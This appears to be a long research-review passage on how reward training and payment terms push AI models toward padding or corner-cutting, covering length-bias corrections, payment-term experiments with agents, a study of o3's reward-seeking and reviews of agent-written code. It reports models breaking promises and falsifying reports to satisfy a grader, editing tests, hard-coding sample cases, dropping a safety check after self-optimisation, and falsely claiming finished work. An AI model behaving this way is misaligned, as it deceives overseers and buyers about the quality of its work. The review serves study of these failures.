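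In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to be brief. On the easiest of five levels of competition mathematics, the original model used 2,814 tokens per problem. The retrained model used 603 and still solved 97.7 percent of the problems, so nearly four-fifths of the original text had been unnecessary.

This result did not require a reward for length, because a pass/fail check does not discourage long output. When Lee and colleagues trained the model further on correctness alone, its average length on 500 problems fell from 5,553 tokens to 4,091 and its accuracy stayed at 88.8 percent. Some of the habit comes from training examples. The report on *Ministral 3* (2026), a family of models from the French company Mistral, describes adding more long reasoning to the training data. Scores in science and mathematics improved, but the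 chat model began to reflect and backtrack excessively.

Newer models can also be strong and brief. In September 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in its index of coding agents while using the fewest tokens.

### How far this resembles padding a bill

An answer padded to please a reward model resembles a padded time-and-materials bill, because in both cases the supplier does better by producing more visible volume. The motive is different. An hourly developer pads for money, and both sides know that hours are a cost. In preference training nobody sends a bill, and the grader gives long answers higher scores because it mistakes volume for quality. (A provider that bills by the token may earn more from long answers, but none of these experiments involved payment.)

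A closer comparison is a client who judges consultants' reports by their thickness. Consultants on a fixed price would also pad their reports, as long as the better chance of acceptance was worth the work of writing extra pages. So switching from hourly to fixed payment would not solve the problem. The client could learn to judge reports better or penalize extra pages, and AI developers have tried the equivalent of both.

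Long reasoning under a correctness check is not padding in this sense, because the extra tokens earn nothing.

### Adjusting comparisons for length

The simplest correction leaves training alone and changes the evaluation. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often a language-model judge prefers their answers to those of a baseline model, and developers could climb the ranking by making answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a statistical adjustment, which *RainbowPO* (2024) describes. In simplified form, it fits

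log-odds of winning = effect of the model + effect of the question + φ × length difference

and then recalculates each model's win rate as if the length difference were zero. Suppose a model wins 60 percent of its comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and its longer answers account for 0.50 of that. Its adjusted win rate is 48 percent. The adjustment raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which is based on people's votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

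The formula that adjusts win rates for length can't distinguish filler from a paragraph the user needed, so it reduces the credit for both. Developers can also still influence the result by asking the model for longer or shorter answers. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), this alone moved one model's adjusted win rate between 23 and 29 percent.

Removing length bias on average can still leave it among answers to the same question. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested a published correction that removes the overall relationship between length and reward. Across all questions, the average correlation dropped from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four newest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before the correction. On mathematics questions, all five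 models still favoured longer answers. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection both choose between answers to the same question, so a correlation of zero across questions gives little protection against length bias.

### Separating length from content

*ODIN* (2024) changes the reward model itself. It gives the reward model two outputs, Q for quality and L for length, whose sum has to predict people's preferences. During training, it adds this term to the usual prediction error:

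|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

Minimising the term moves the effect of length from Q to L. The developer then discards L and trains the language model on Q. This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length and produced better answers at a given length than a plain length penalty.

If good answers really are longer on average, though, a quality score with no correlation to length will undervalue some of them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found signs of this overcorrection in current reward models. The developers of several of these models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. For many school mathematics questions, the researchers wrote a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a wordy version of the correct answer. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer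 over the wrong one equally often whether it was short or wordy. An older reward model did much better when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer ones did worse, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues correct this after training. They take the internal numbers h from which the reward model calculates its score, find the direction p that separates wordy answers from concise ones, and remove it:

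corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

On a separate benchmark, the older model's correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When the reward models selected the best of 64 attempts at each mathematics question, the correction raised average accuracy modestly, from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

### Charging for length

Developers can also charge for length directly, by subtracting a token penalty from the reward:

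new reward = R − λ × tokens/100

The share-rate model predicts that a penalty on length will reduce unchecked quality as well as waste. Lamparth and colleagues tested such a penalty on a small Llama model, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four training runs at each setting. Average length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the highest. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but accuracy on trivia questions that the model had to answer in its own words fell from 56 to 41 percent. The model also stated more confidence in its answers, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them.

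One likely reason is that expressing doubt, with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", takes extra tokens. Reward models also penalize such phrases. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer contained one. A model that drops its caveats therefore saves tokens and gets a higher reward. This is quality shading, and the correction would have looked like a success if only answer length had been measured. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found that none reported enough about other faults to show that the method had removed the bias rather than replaced it with another.

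Length penalties can do more damage in reasoning, where the grader checks the final answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and the developer deducts up to 0.3 for using the full token limit. If a full-length attempt solves a problem 20 percent of the time, it scores 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 on average. An instant wrong guess scores about 0, so the model does better by giving up. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common alternative, which penalizes length only when the answer is correct. The full-length attempt then averages 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, which is better than guessing.

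Lee and colleagues compared rules of both kinds on Qwen3-1.7B, training for up to 1,200 steps:

| Training rule | Accuracy on 500 problems | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Reward for correctness only | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Charge for length on every answer | 68.0% | 561 |
| Fixed bonus for short correct answers, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| The same bonus, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
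| Bonus for short correct answers, adjusted during training | 88.4% | 2,134 |

They blame the collapse on how the training method compares answers. It samples 16 answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every answer is wrong, length is the only difference between them, and the division magnifies it. With two wrong answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, the shorter one gets +1 and the longer one −1, however small the charge. All eight versions that tied the reward for wrong answers to their length eventually collapsed. (The formula printed for some of them would reward longer wrong answers, contrary to the paper's explanation, so the plain charge in the table is the clearest evidence.)

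The adjusted bonus avoided this by measuring length against the model's own recent average and reducing the pressure on length whenever accuracy dropped. Accuracy on the hardest problems still fell from 78.4 to 74.6 percent, though this could be chance because that level has few problems. The experiment used one small model, and larger ones may be more stable.

Other results also favour length penalties that depend on the task. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a penalty on the whole answer cut reasoning by over 56 percent but lowered accuracy by 3.9 percent on the same 500 problems. A penalty that varied between steps cut the average length from 4,676 tokens to 3,486 with no loss of accuracy. *SmartThinker* (2026), which estimates a suitable length for each question, reports reasoning up to 52.6 percent shorter and accuracy up to 16.6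 percent higher. A fixed target length is a poor substitute because a model can reach it by repeating itself, as the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) points out.

Penalizing length sometimes replaces padding with corner-cutting, depending on what the grader checks. On easy mathematics problems, where only the correct answer matters, the penalty removed waste. On open questions, the model saved tokens partly by giving up accuracy and honest expressions of doubt, which the reward model measured poorly.

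An instruction can have a similar effect without any training. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the company's attempt to make its coding agent less wordy in April 2026. Anthropic told the agent to write at most 25 words between actions and, unless the task needed more detail, at most 100 in its final reply. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. After users complained about the agent's work, Anthropic ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop in performance, and withdrew the instruction four days after release.

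## Experiments that put AI agents under different payment terms

A customer's payment terms reach an AI agent only as text in its instructions, such as an offer of a fixed price or a bonus for good work. Economic models usually assume that the supplier does whatever pays best. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent can act on it, and proposes measuring how much an agent's behaviour changes when the terms change.

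Payment might affect an agent through the terms the agent reads or through the reward used to train it. Researchers have recently tested both, mostly in simulations and on short tasks.

### Telling a model what each choice pays

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a text game in which helping a colleague costs money. Two agents each have a list of options with their values. One option on each list is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. Each agent can either answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or give up that reward and pay a fee, k, to look up the unsafe option on the other's list. An agent that pays for the lookup can post a warning before both agents choose an option. A developer faces a similar choice when deciding whether to spend an unpaid hour checking that an import tool won't damage another team's records.

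To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the second agent with a script that made the team succeed whenever the first agent paid for the query. Success was worth 1 to the team, and the first agent received a stated share of it, α. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should query when

α > 0.35 + k

With a fee of 0.10, the agent needs a share above 45 percent. At a 40 percent share, a query that costs 0.45 still gains the team 1, but the agent loses 0.05 by making it.

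Five models each made 3,015 decisions of this kind. Three of them switched close to the predicted point:

| Model | Queries when the agent would lose 0.05 | Queries at break-even | Queries when the agent would gain 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

The other two, Claude Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1, queried more than half the time at every share and fee. Fable queried in 97.9 percent of the decisions where querying cost it money, although it correctly identified the better-paying choice every time Malenfant tested its understanding. In their explanations, the models sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent away from the unsafe option. Opus was less consistent than it appears in the table, since it queried in 46.3 percent of all the decisions where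 querying lost money.

These differences would matter to a buyer choosing a contract. Kirshner, Pan and Wu's *The AI agent's dilemma* (2025), which Malenfant cites, covers incentive, trust and bonus contracts for language models, the same three types that Fehr and colleagues offered to students in Munich. Voluntary bonuses worked in Munich because enough people wanted to share gains fairly. Among AI agents, the share of fair-minded suppliers may depend mainly on which model the buyer picks.

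The agents' behavior depended on the set-up as well as the model. When two copies of a model played the whole game without a script, each earned 0.65 − k if both queried, where k is the query fee, and 0.35 if neither did. Querying together therefore benefited the pair up to a fee of 0.30, but above 0.15 an agent could do better by answering its own question and relying on its partner's warning. Sol had followed its own payoff closely in the scripted test, but here it stayed nearer to the pair's interest, querying 70 percent of the time at a fee of 0.30 and 4.4 percent at 0.40. Fable went the other way, querying 55.6 percent of the time when queries were free and 5.6 percent at a fee of 0.15.

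### Optimising for the score

Malenfant also let models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions to raise their scores. The success rate of Muse's teams rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, while their query rate fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. The new instructions contained a shortcut that worked because the highest-value option was always the unsafe one in the games used for this optimisation. The agents could therefore take the second-best option without checking anything.

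When Malenfant broke the link between value and danger, Muse's success rate with the new instructions fell to 12.5 percent, compared with 89.1 percent with the original instructions. When the lowest-value option became the unsafe one, the new instructions' success rate fell to zero, compared with 100 percent for the original ones. The score covered the final choice but not whether anyone had looked up the danger, and optimisation removed the lookup. This is minimum-compliance delivery, even though nobody trained the model's weights. An import tool could fail in the same way if its developer noticed that every duplicate in the sample files came last and wrote a rule that deletes the last row.

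A second scoring rule credited a query only when it led to a better result than the agents could have reached without querying. To make this rule informative, the optimiser replayed each game with the danger in different places, so no shortcut worked every time. Muse then queried at every opportunity and succeeded in all three versions of the game.

Models do less well when they have to write the terms themselves. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts in ordinary language and then carried them out over time. They got less value from their contracts than a simple rule that makes concessions, and they left out contingencies that they could easily have described. They also broke contracts when doing so benefited them, and both sides lost the gains from trade. The paper concludes that an economy of AI agents will need institutional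 incentives.

### Performance pay in a simulated job market

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) compared a flat fee with performance-linked pay in AI-Work, a simulated gig market where language models compete for small jobs. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or spends the round training, which earns nothing immediately but improves its skill at one kind of job. The platform chooses among bids by price and by reputation, a public score based on earlier work.

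The flat fee pays the winner the price it bid. Performance-linked pay multiplies that price by the quality of the work, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent bids $100 and has a skill of 0.5, so its work has an average quality of 0.5. It earns $100 under the flat fee and about $50 under performance-linked pay. Each round of training closes a tenth of the gap between its skill and 1, so ten rounds would raise its skill to 0.83 and its performance-linked pay to about $83. The flat fee would still be $100, and training would help only by improving the agent's reputation.

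Performance-linked pay raised average client utility from 0.31 to 0.66, and it helped in every version of the market that Chiu and colleagues tried. In the main runs, however, the models did none of the actual work. The simulation generated each quality score from the agent's skill level, so an agent on a flat fee could deliver worse work only by having trained less, not by putting less effort into a job. The experiment therefore supports the idea that performance pay encourages suppliers to invest in skill, but it did not test whether performance pay reduces quality shading.

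The effect on investment is less clear than the headline figures make it look. Training rose on average, but the effect varied with the design of the reputation system, while client utility rose under every design. Some of the gain in utility may therefore have come from changes in what agents bid or in which agents won the jobs.

When the platform published the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut each other and trained less than they did when bids stayed sealed. Winning bids late in the simulation fell from 71 to 61 percent of the client's budget. A buyer who runs an open auction to get a lower price may therefore end up with less skilled suppliers later.

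The agents responded to changes in pay without retraining. In one test, Chiu and colleagues temporarily cut the budget for each job to $1. Agents instructed to assess their own skill, watch their rivals and plan ahead trained in 25.3 percent of rounds during the slump, compared with 8.9 percent in normal conditions, and wrote in their reasoning that the slump was a good time to invest. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* also found that payment terms work as theory predicts, but its buyer and supplier were bandit algorithms, simple programs that learn from repeated payoffs which option earns most. Because these programs are designed to follow payoffs, they can't show how a language model would respond to an offer.

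### A fuller statement of work

A buyer's terms also include the description of the job. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) left payment out and changed only how fully the instructions described the work. Agents built on two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and the weaker Haiku 4.5, did ten small tasks on a program of about 600 lines. One task was to fix a sign-up form that rejected valid email addresses.

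Some agents got a request like one a colleague might write. Others got a contract that listed the objective, the files they could change, the evidence they had to supply and the acceptance criteria. In four more runs, the contract also required a report with fixed headings.

All 64 runs passed tests that the agents never saw, and no agent changed a file it shouldn't have. The tasks were too easy for a contract to improve the result, so the experiment can't show whether a better statement of work prevents shading on harder jobs. The contract did change the reports that the agents wrote about their work:

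| Element of the report | Ordinary request | Contract | Contract with required headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed files, with reasons | 7% | 93% | 100% |
| Known limitations | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Remaining risks | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Checklist for the reviewer | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The agents usually supplied the evidence their instructions asked for and almost never supplied it otherwise. In this respect they delivered the minimum, although few human developers would list the remaining risks unasked after fixing an email form. Supplying the evidence took extra work, as runs with a contract used 13 percent more tokens and took 38 percent longer.

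The language model Sonnet 4.6 wrote all 192 reviews, three for each run, without knowing which instructions the agent had received. On a five-point scale, it rated the evidence at 4.73 with a contract and 3.90 without one. The contract also more than doubled the average length of the reports, and model judges often favour longer text, so human reviewers might see a smaller improvement. Still, a list of changed files is useful to anyone who has to approve the work.

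In four of the 30 matched comparisons, the reviewers scored the contract run lower on staying within the task because they thought the agent had done too much, for example by adding a new file of tests where a small edit would have been enough. The average score fell only from 5.00 to 4.87, which could be chance. The reviewers had also seen a short description of the task but not the contract, which may have prompted the extra tests. Schmalbach recommends stating in the contract whether the buyer wants more than the minimum. This seems sensible, because somebody has to read and maintain every extra test.

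### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Unlike the experiments described so far, the one in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) directly changed what models believed about their own training. It used versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at four points during a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The researchers wanted to find out whether o3 did what its users and developers wanted or what it thought its grader would reward. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two, because graders usually reward what developers want.

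Højmark and colleagues decided against the simplest approach, telling the model in its instructions what the grader prefers, because a model might not believe a strange claim, or might recognise the test and do what it thought the evaluators wanted. In one of their examples, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so.

Højmark and colleagues trained the models further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, that described what each party wanted. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the models had no behaviour to copy. The researchers made two copies of each version with opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

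Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise: grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
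| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both versions broke the promise less often in the second case, and the difference was much larger for the late version. A model that followed its developers would have broken it more often. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, gave a similar result.

Dishonesty is an unusual thing to teach a model about, so Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, and measured each party's pull as

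log-odds of the style when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't − log-odds of the style when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't

Log-odds are useful because a model that already uses double quotes 95 percent of the time can't gain many percentage points. On this scale, the difference in promise-breaking would be about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence relative to every other party grew between the early and late versions, while the other parties' influence relative to one another changed much less. So the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing documents. The growth in the grader's influence was clear on two of the four main tests and uneven on the other two.

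Training that rewarded cheating had an even larger effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on programming tasks, which the models learned to pass by editing the tests. The grader's preference changed coding style by an average of 86 percentage points in the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model, and by 15 points in the trained Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original. The documents never mentioned cheating, so the trained models had probably learned a more general habit of looking for what the grader prefers.

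The evidence for growth during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model on short programming tasks. The extra documents also changed behaviour, so the percentages don't show how often the released o3 breaks promises, and the difference between copies is more informative than either figure alone. Both early copies broke the promise less often than the early version did before reading any documents, perhaps because the documents kept mentioning honesty.

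### Stated payment or training reward

Late o3 resembles a supplier that ignores the statement of work and finds out what the acceptance check covers. Nobody had offered it anything for passing, but its training had made its behaviour depend on what it believed a grader would reward.

Training reward can also shape behavior without any such belief. A model whose short answers kept scoring well might write short answers out of habit, even after learning that its grader now likes long ones. If the company buying an import tool uses an agent that tries to pass the check, the agent will probably handle duplicate customers if it thinks a test covers them. An agent with a fixed habit of skipping such work may need an explicit instruction or more training. The first agent is easier to influence but less trustworthy when it believes nobody will check its work.

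A payment stated in the instructions works differently again. The students in the Munich experiment took their earnings home, but a model has no use for the 0.35 it gives up. Acting on a stated payoff is therefore closer to following an instruction, and a model can understand the instruction but prioritise something else, as Fable did. This is a problem for the assumption that agents maximise income minus cost, which Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen adopt. In the scripted test, the assumption fitted Sol and Nemotron well but Fable badly.

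*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* treats the reward as one contract and the user's prompt as another, which the model accepts or rejects through its response. The two can conflict. For example, a company might offer a generous hourly rate for careful work to an agent whose training penalised every token.

An experiment could separate the effects of stated payment and training reward by training one copy of a model with a token penalty and another without. Each copy would build an import tool, and would be told in half its runs that the job pays a fixed price and in the other half that it pays an hourly rate. Researchers would then check how the tools handle duplicates, which no visible test covers. If stated payment causes agents to skimp on untested work, both copies should do worse under the fixed price. If training reward causes it, the copy with the token penalty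 should do worse under either contract. The payment terms would have to appear as an ordinary detail of the project, or the agents might recognise that they are being tested.

So far, there is better evidence that training reward causes shading than that stated pay does. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty in training made answers less accurate with no payment involved, whereas none of the studies of stated pay measured the quality of work a model had actually done.

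## Reviews of finished agent work against what was asked

If an AI agent delivers little beyond what the acceptance check covers, a careful reviewer should rate its work lower than the check result suggests. In 2026, several research groups carefully reviewed agents' work, mostly code, and found that it often passes its tests but falls well short of the request. Cutting corners explains only part of the shortfall, because agents also misunderstand requests and take on jobs they can't do.

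### What maintainers thought of passing code

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a fix. The grader then runs tests the agent hasn't seen. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how many of the passing fixes the projects would accept.

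METR recruited four maintainers from three of these projects, scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation tool) and pytest (a testing tool). It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 by people, without knowing which were which. The projects had originally accepted all 47 human changes, but the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them this time, so a strict reviewer also rejects a good deal of acceptable work.

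METR corrected for this by dividing acceptance rates by 68 percent. Suppose a model's fixes pass the tests on 60 of 100 problems and the maintainers would accept 24. The corrected acceptance rate is 24/0.68, or about 35 percent, so the gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate shrinks from 36 points to 25. Across the five models, the correction reduced the average gap from 34.9 points to 24.2. Even with the correction, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

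The tests were seldom too strict. The maintainers also reviewed 31 failed fixes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

Most rejections fell into one of three categories:

- The change didn't solve the problem, or it had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code in the project.
- The code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

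The first two are errors that the tests missed. The third is a clear case of unchecked quality, though long-winded code could also come from models' habit of writing long answers. The mix varied between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 problems, against 51 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its fixes. Many fixes that would once have failed the tests now failed on code quality instead. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 61 and 63 problems, yet GPT-5's code was substantially worse. Jørgensen's six human suppliers also showed that similar test results can hide large differences in quality.

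METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after the maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with style and conventions. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the old human changes. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the original human fixes averaged only about 17 lines. Even when METR counted any change more than 80 percent of the way to being acceptable, scores were about half those from the automated tests.

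The study compares two checks on the same work. It doesn't include versions of the models trained without tests, so it shows that unchecked quality was often low but not that training on tests lowered it.

### A grader built from maintainers' standards

A buyer could respond by putting the maintainers' standards into the acceptance check. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark that does this. They work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 maintainers of well-known open-source projects wrote the 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The grader covers six areas:

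| Area | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Runs tests, which a language model may first adapt to the agent's choice of names |
| No damage to existing code | Runs the project's own commands |
| Build and style | Runs the project's build and formatting checks |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Limits which files and how many lines the change can touch |
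| Code quality | A language model judges the code against written criteria |

Some criteria are *blockers*, meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that fails them. An attempt that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other attempt scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. A model's score is the average of five attempts at each task. For example, if an agent builds the import tool five times, three versions might score 0.9, losing a little for unclear names, while two score zero because they lose duplicate customers. The average is 0.54, although no version scored near that.

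In one task, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings in a C++ program and use it everywhere. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the screen the old way. Users would see no difference today, but if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each would go there. This counts as a blocker under the criteria, though a test of the program's output would miss it.

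The author of each task also tests the check. They first try to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, as a lazy or hostile programmer might. They then write a valid but unusual solution, which has to pass. A company buying an import tool could test its twenty sample files the same way before it signs anything.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. Version 1.1 later revised the rules and gives zero to attempts that the graders flag for unfair use of the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

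### Widening the check again

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43 percent more blocking criteria and puts more weight on "thoroughness", meaning correctness that an agent should infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if the request describes a bug in one function and a neighbouring function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. For the import tool, this might mean noticing that a date error in one office's files also affects another's.

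| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

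The gap between the best and worst models grew from under 11 points in version 1.1 to almost 28 in version 2.0. Stricter criteria may explain only part of the increase, because the tasks also grew. The model solutions change 67 percent more files and 89 percent more lines, and weaker models may struggle with bigger jobs. Grading one set of solutions against both lists of criteria would separate the two effects. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, so even the strongest models lose about half the marks.

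The table's scores for SWE-2 and Kimi K3 bear on whether training teaches minimum compliance. Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). SWE-2 scored 5.8 points higher than Kimi K3 on version 1.1 and 6.2 points higher on version 2.0. If the extra training had mainly taught the model to satisfy the narrower check, this lead should have shrunk when the check widened. SWE-2 did drop from third place to sixth among the eight models, but Kimi K3 lost about as many points, so the weakness probably came from the starting model. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and Cognition built both the benchmark and SWE-2, so its training may have rewarded some of the same qualities as the benchmark.

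### Requirements that agents noticed and set aside

A low score doesn't reveal whether the agent overlooked a requirement or decided against meeting it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, studied the second possibility. By *specification satisficing* they mean that an agent considers a choice that would meet a stated requirement, then settles on one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. ("Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for taking an option that is good enough.)

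One of their tasks was to extend cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. When some fields fail to convert, users should be able to supply new data that repairs the failed fields without changing the good ones. An agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash first planned to apply the new data only to the failed fields, but then chose to merge in all of it, which can overwrite good fields. The agent wrote that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code failed 2 of 69 tests.

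Wang and Zhang sorted the agents' reasons into four types and counted how often two models gave each on 113 tasks:

| Reason | What it might look like for the import tool | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation: the requirement can mean something else | "All records" means all valid records | 36 | 77 |
| Narrowed scope: some cases won't arise | No customer will deal with two offices | 22 | 95 |
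| Lowered standard: a weaker version will do | Listing duplicates is as good as merging them | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict: the requirement clashes with another | Checking every record would make the import too slow | 13 | 23 |

Luna reported at least one such choice in 61 of the 113 tasks, and DeepSeek in 105. These figures probably overstate the problem, because they include cases where the agent was still undecided. Two AI systems labelled the agents' reports, not the final code, and a human author checked only the labels they disagreed on. An agent asked where it departed from the instructions may also make up a departure to be helpful.

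An agent that has talked itself into a choice doesn't regard it as a mistake, so Wang and Zhang had to take some care in getting the agents to report these choices. Just before the agent started writing code, they messaged it, posing as the project's maintainers. They said they might revise the task description and asked where the agent had decided to handle a requirement differently. In the next message, they told the agent that the description would stay as it was and asked it to check each reported choice against the description.

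Luna reconsidered all 90 of its choices. On the 61 tasks involved, it then passed 55.7 percent, compared with 47.1 percent for the same agent without the messages. On the other 52 tasks, the messages made little difference (42.3 percent against 40.9). Over four runs of all 113 tasks, the pass rate rose from 44.3 to 50.2 percent, and the cost per task rose by 39 percent. Only asking the agent to check its plan for mistakes barely changed its pass rate.

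The improvement on the 61 tasks was about five tasks, or roughly a sixth of the failures. DeepSeek's pass rate also rose on tasks where it reported one or two such choices, but fell from 54.2 to 44.4 percent on tasks with three or more. Most of the failures therefore had another cause, or a fault that a second look couldn't repair.

Agents sometimes cheat on tests by writing code that recognises the test cases or by altering the tests. Wang and Zhang distinguish satisficing from this, since an agent can't see whether a test will catch its choice. The difference will matter little to a buyer who receives a tool that lists duplicates when the contract required it to merge them. But satisficing is easier to prevent, because the agent changes some of its choices when someone makes it review them.

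### Passing the samples and failing the rest

Buyers often let a supplier test its work on a few examples and then use the product on everything else. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this arrangement with 25 jobs in which a coding agent had to build, extend or improve another AI agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. For the building and extending jobs, the coding agent received a written requirement and two sample cases. It could submit its product for scoring on the samples, read the feedback and try again. The researchers then froze the product and ran it on six new cases, which also covered written requirements missing from the samples.

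This comes closest to a direct test of the prediction. The coding agent knew everything the buyer wanted but could see its score on only some of the requirements. Of the 50 attempts to build a product from nothing, 11 scored at least 90 out of 100 on the sample cases, but those 11 products averaged 9.9 on the new cases. One of them had the two sample cases written into its code. When the job was to improve an existing agent, one coding agent wrote recipes for the types of task it could see and used keywords to choose among them. Its score rose by 59.4 points on the visible tasks and fell by 15.1 on the hidden ones.

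A supplier that cared only about passing the check would behave like this, but other results suggest a lack of ability. The 50 attempts averaged 11.2 on the new cases. In 58 percent of the traced runs, the product crashed, timed out or produced nothing valid. Feedback often didn't help. In eight of ten attempts to extend existing software, one coding agent delivered a product that still broke a requirement named in the feedback. A supplier trying to pass the check at the lowest cost would fix that fault first.

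Changing the terms made only a moderate difference. On two jobs, providing two sample cases instead of none raised the average score by about 30 points, but four samples were no better than two. Telling the agent to write more test cases and try the whole product raised the average on one job from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the normal variation between attempts, and hardly changed the other. Each condition had only three attempts, and scores can vary greatly between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol added the same feature to a tutoring program three times and scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5, so a model may fail most attempts at a job it is able to do.

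Wang and colleagues also compared the coding agents' final reports with the record of what the agents had done. Six of 42 reports on newly built products claimed that work was complete when the record showed otherwise. None of the reports that admitted a partial failure contained such a false claim. A buyer can therefore trust an agent's admission of a problem more than its claim that the work is complete.

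### Design work that met the formal requirements

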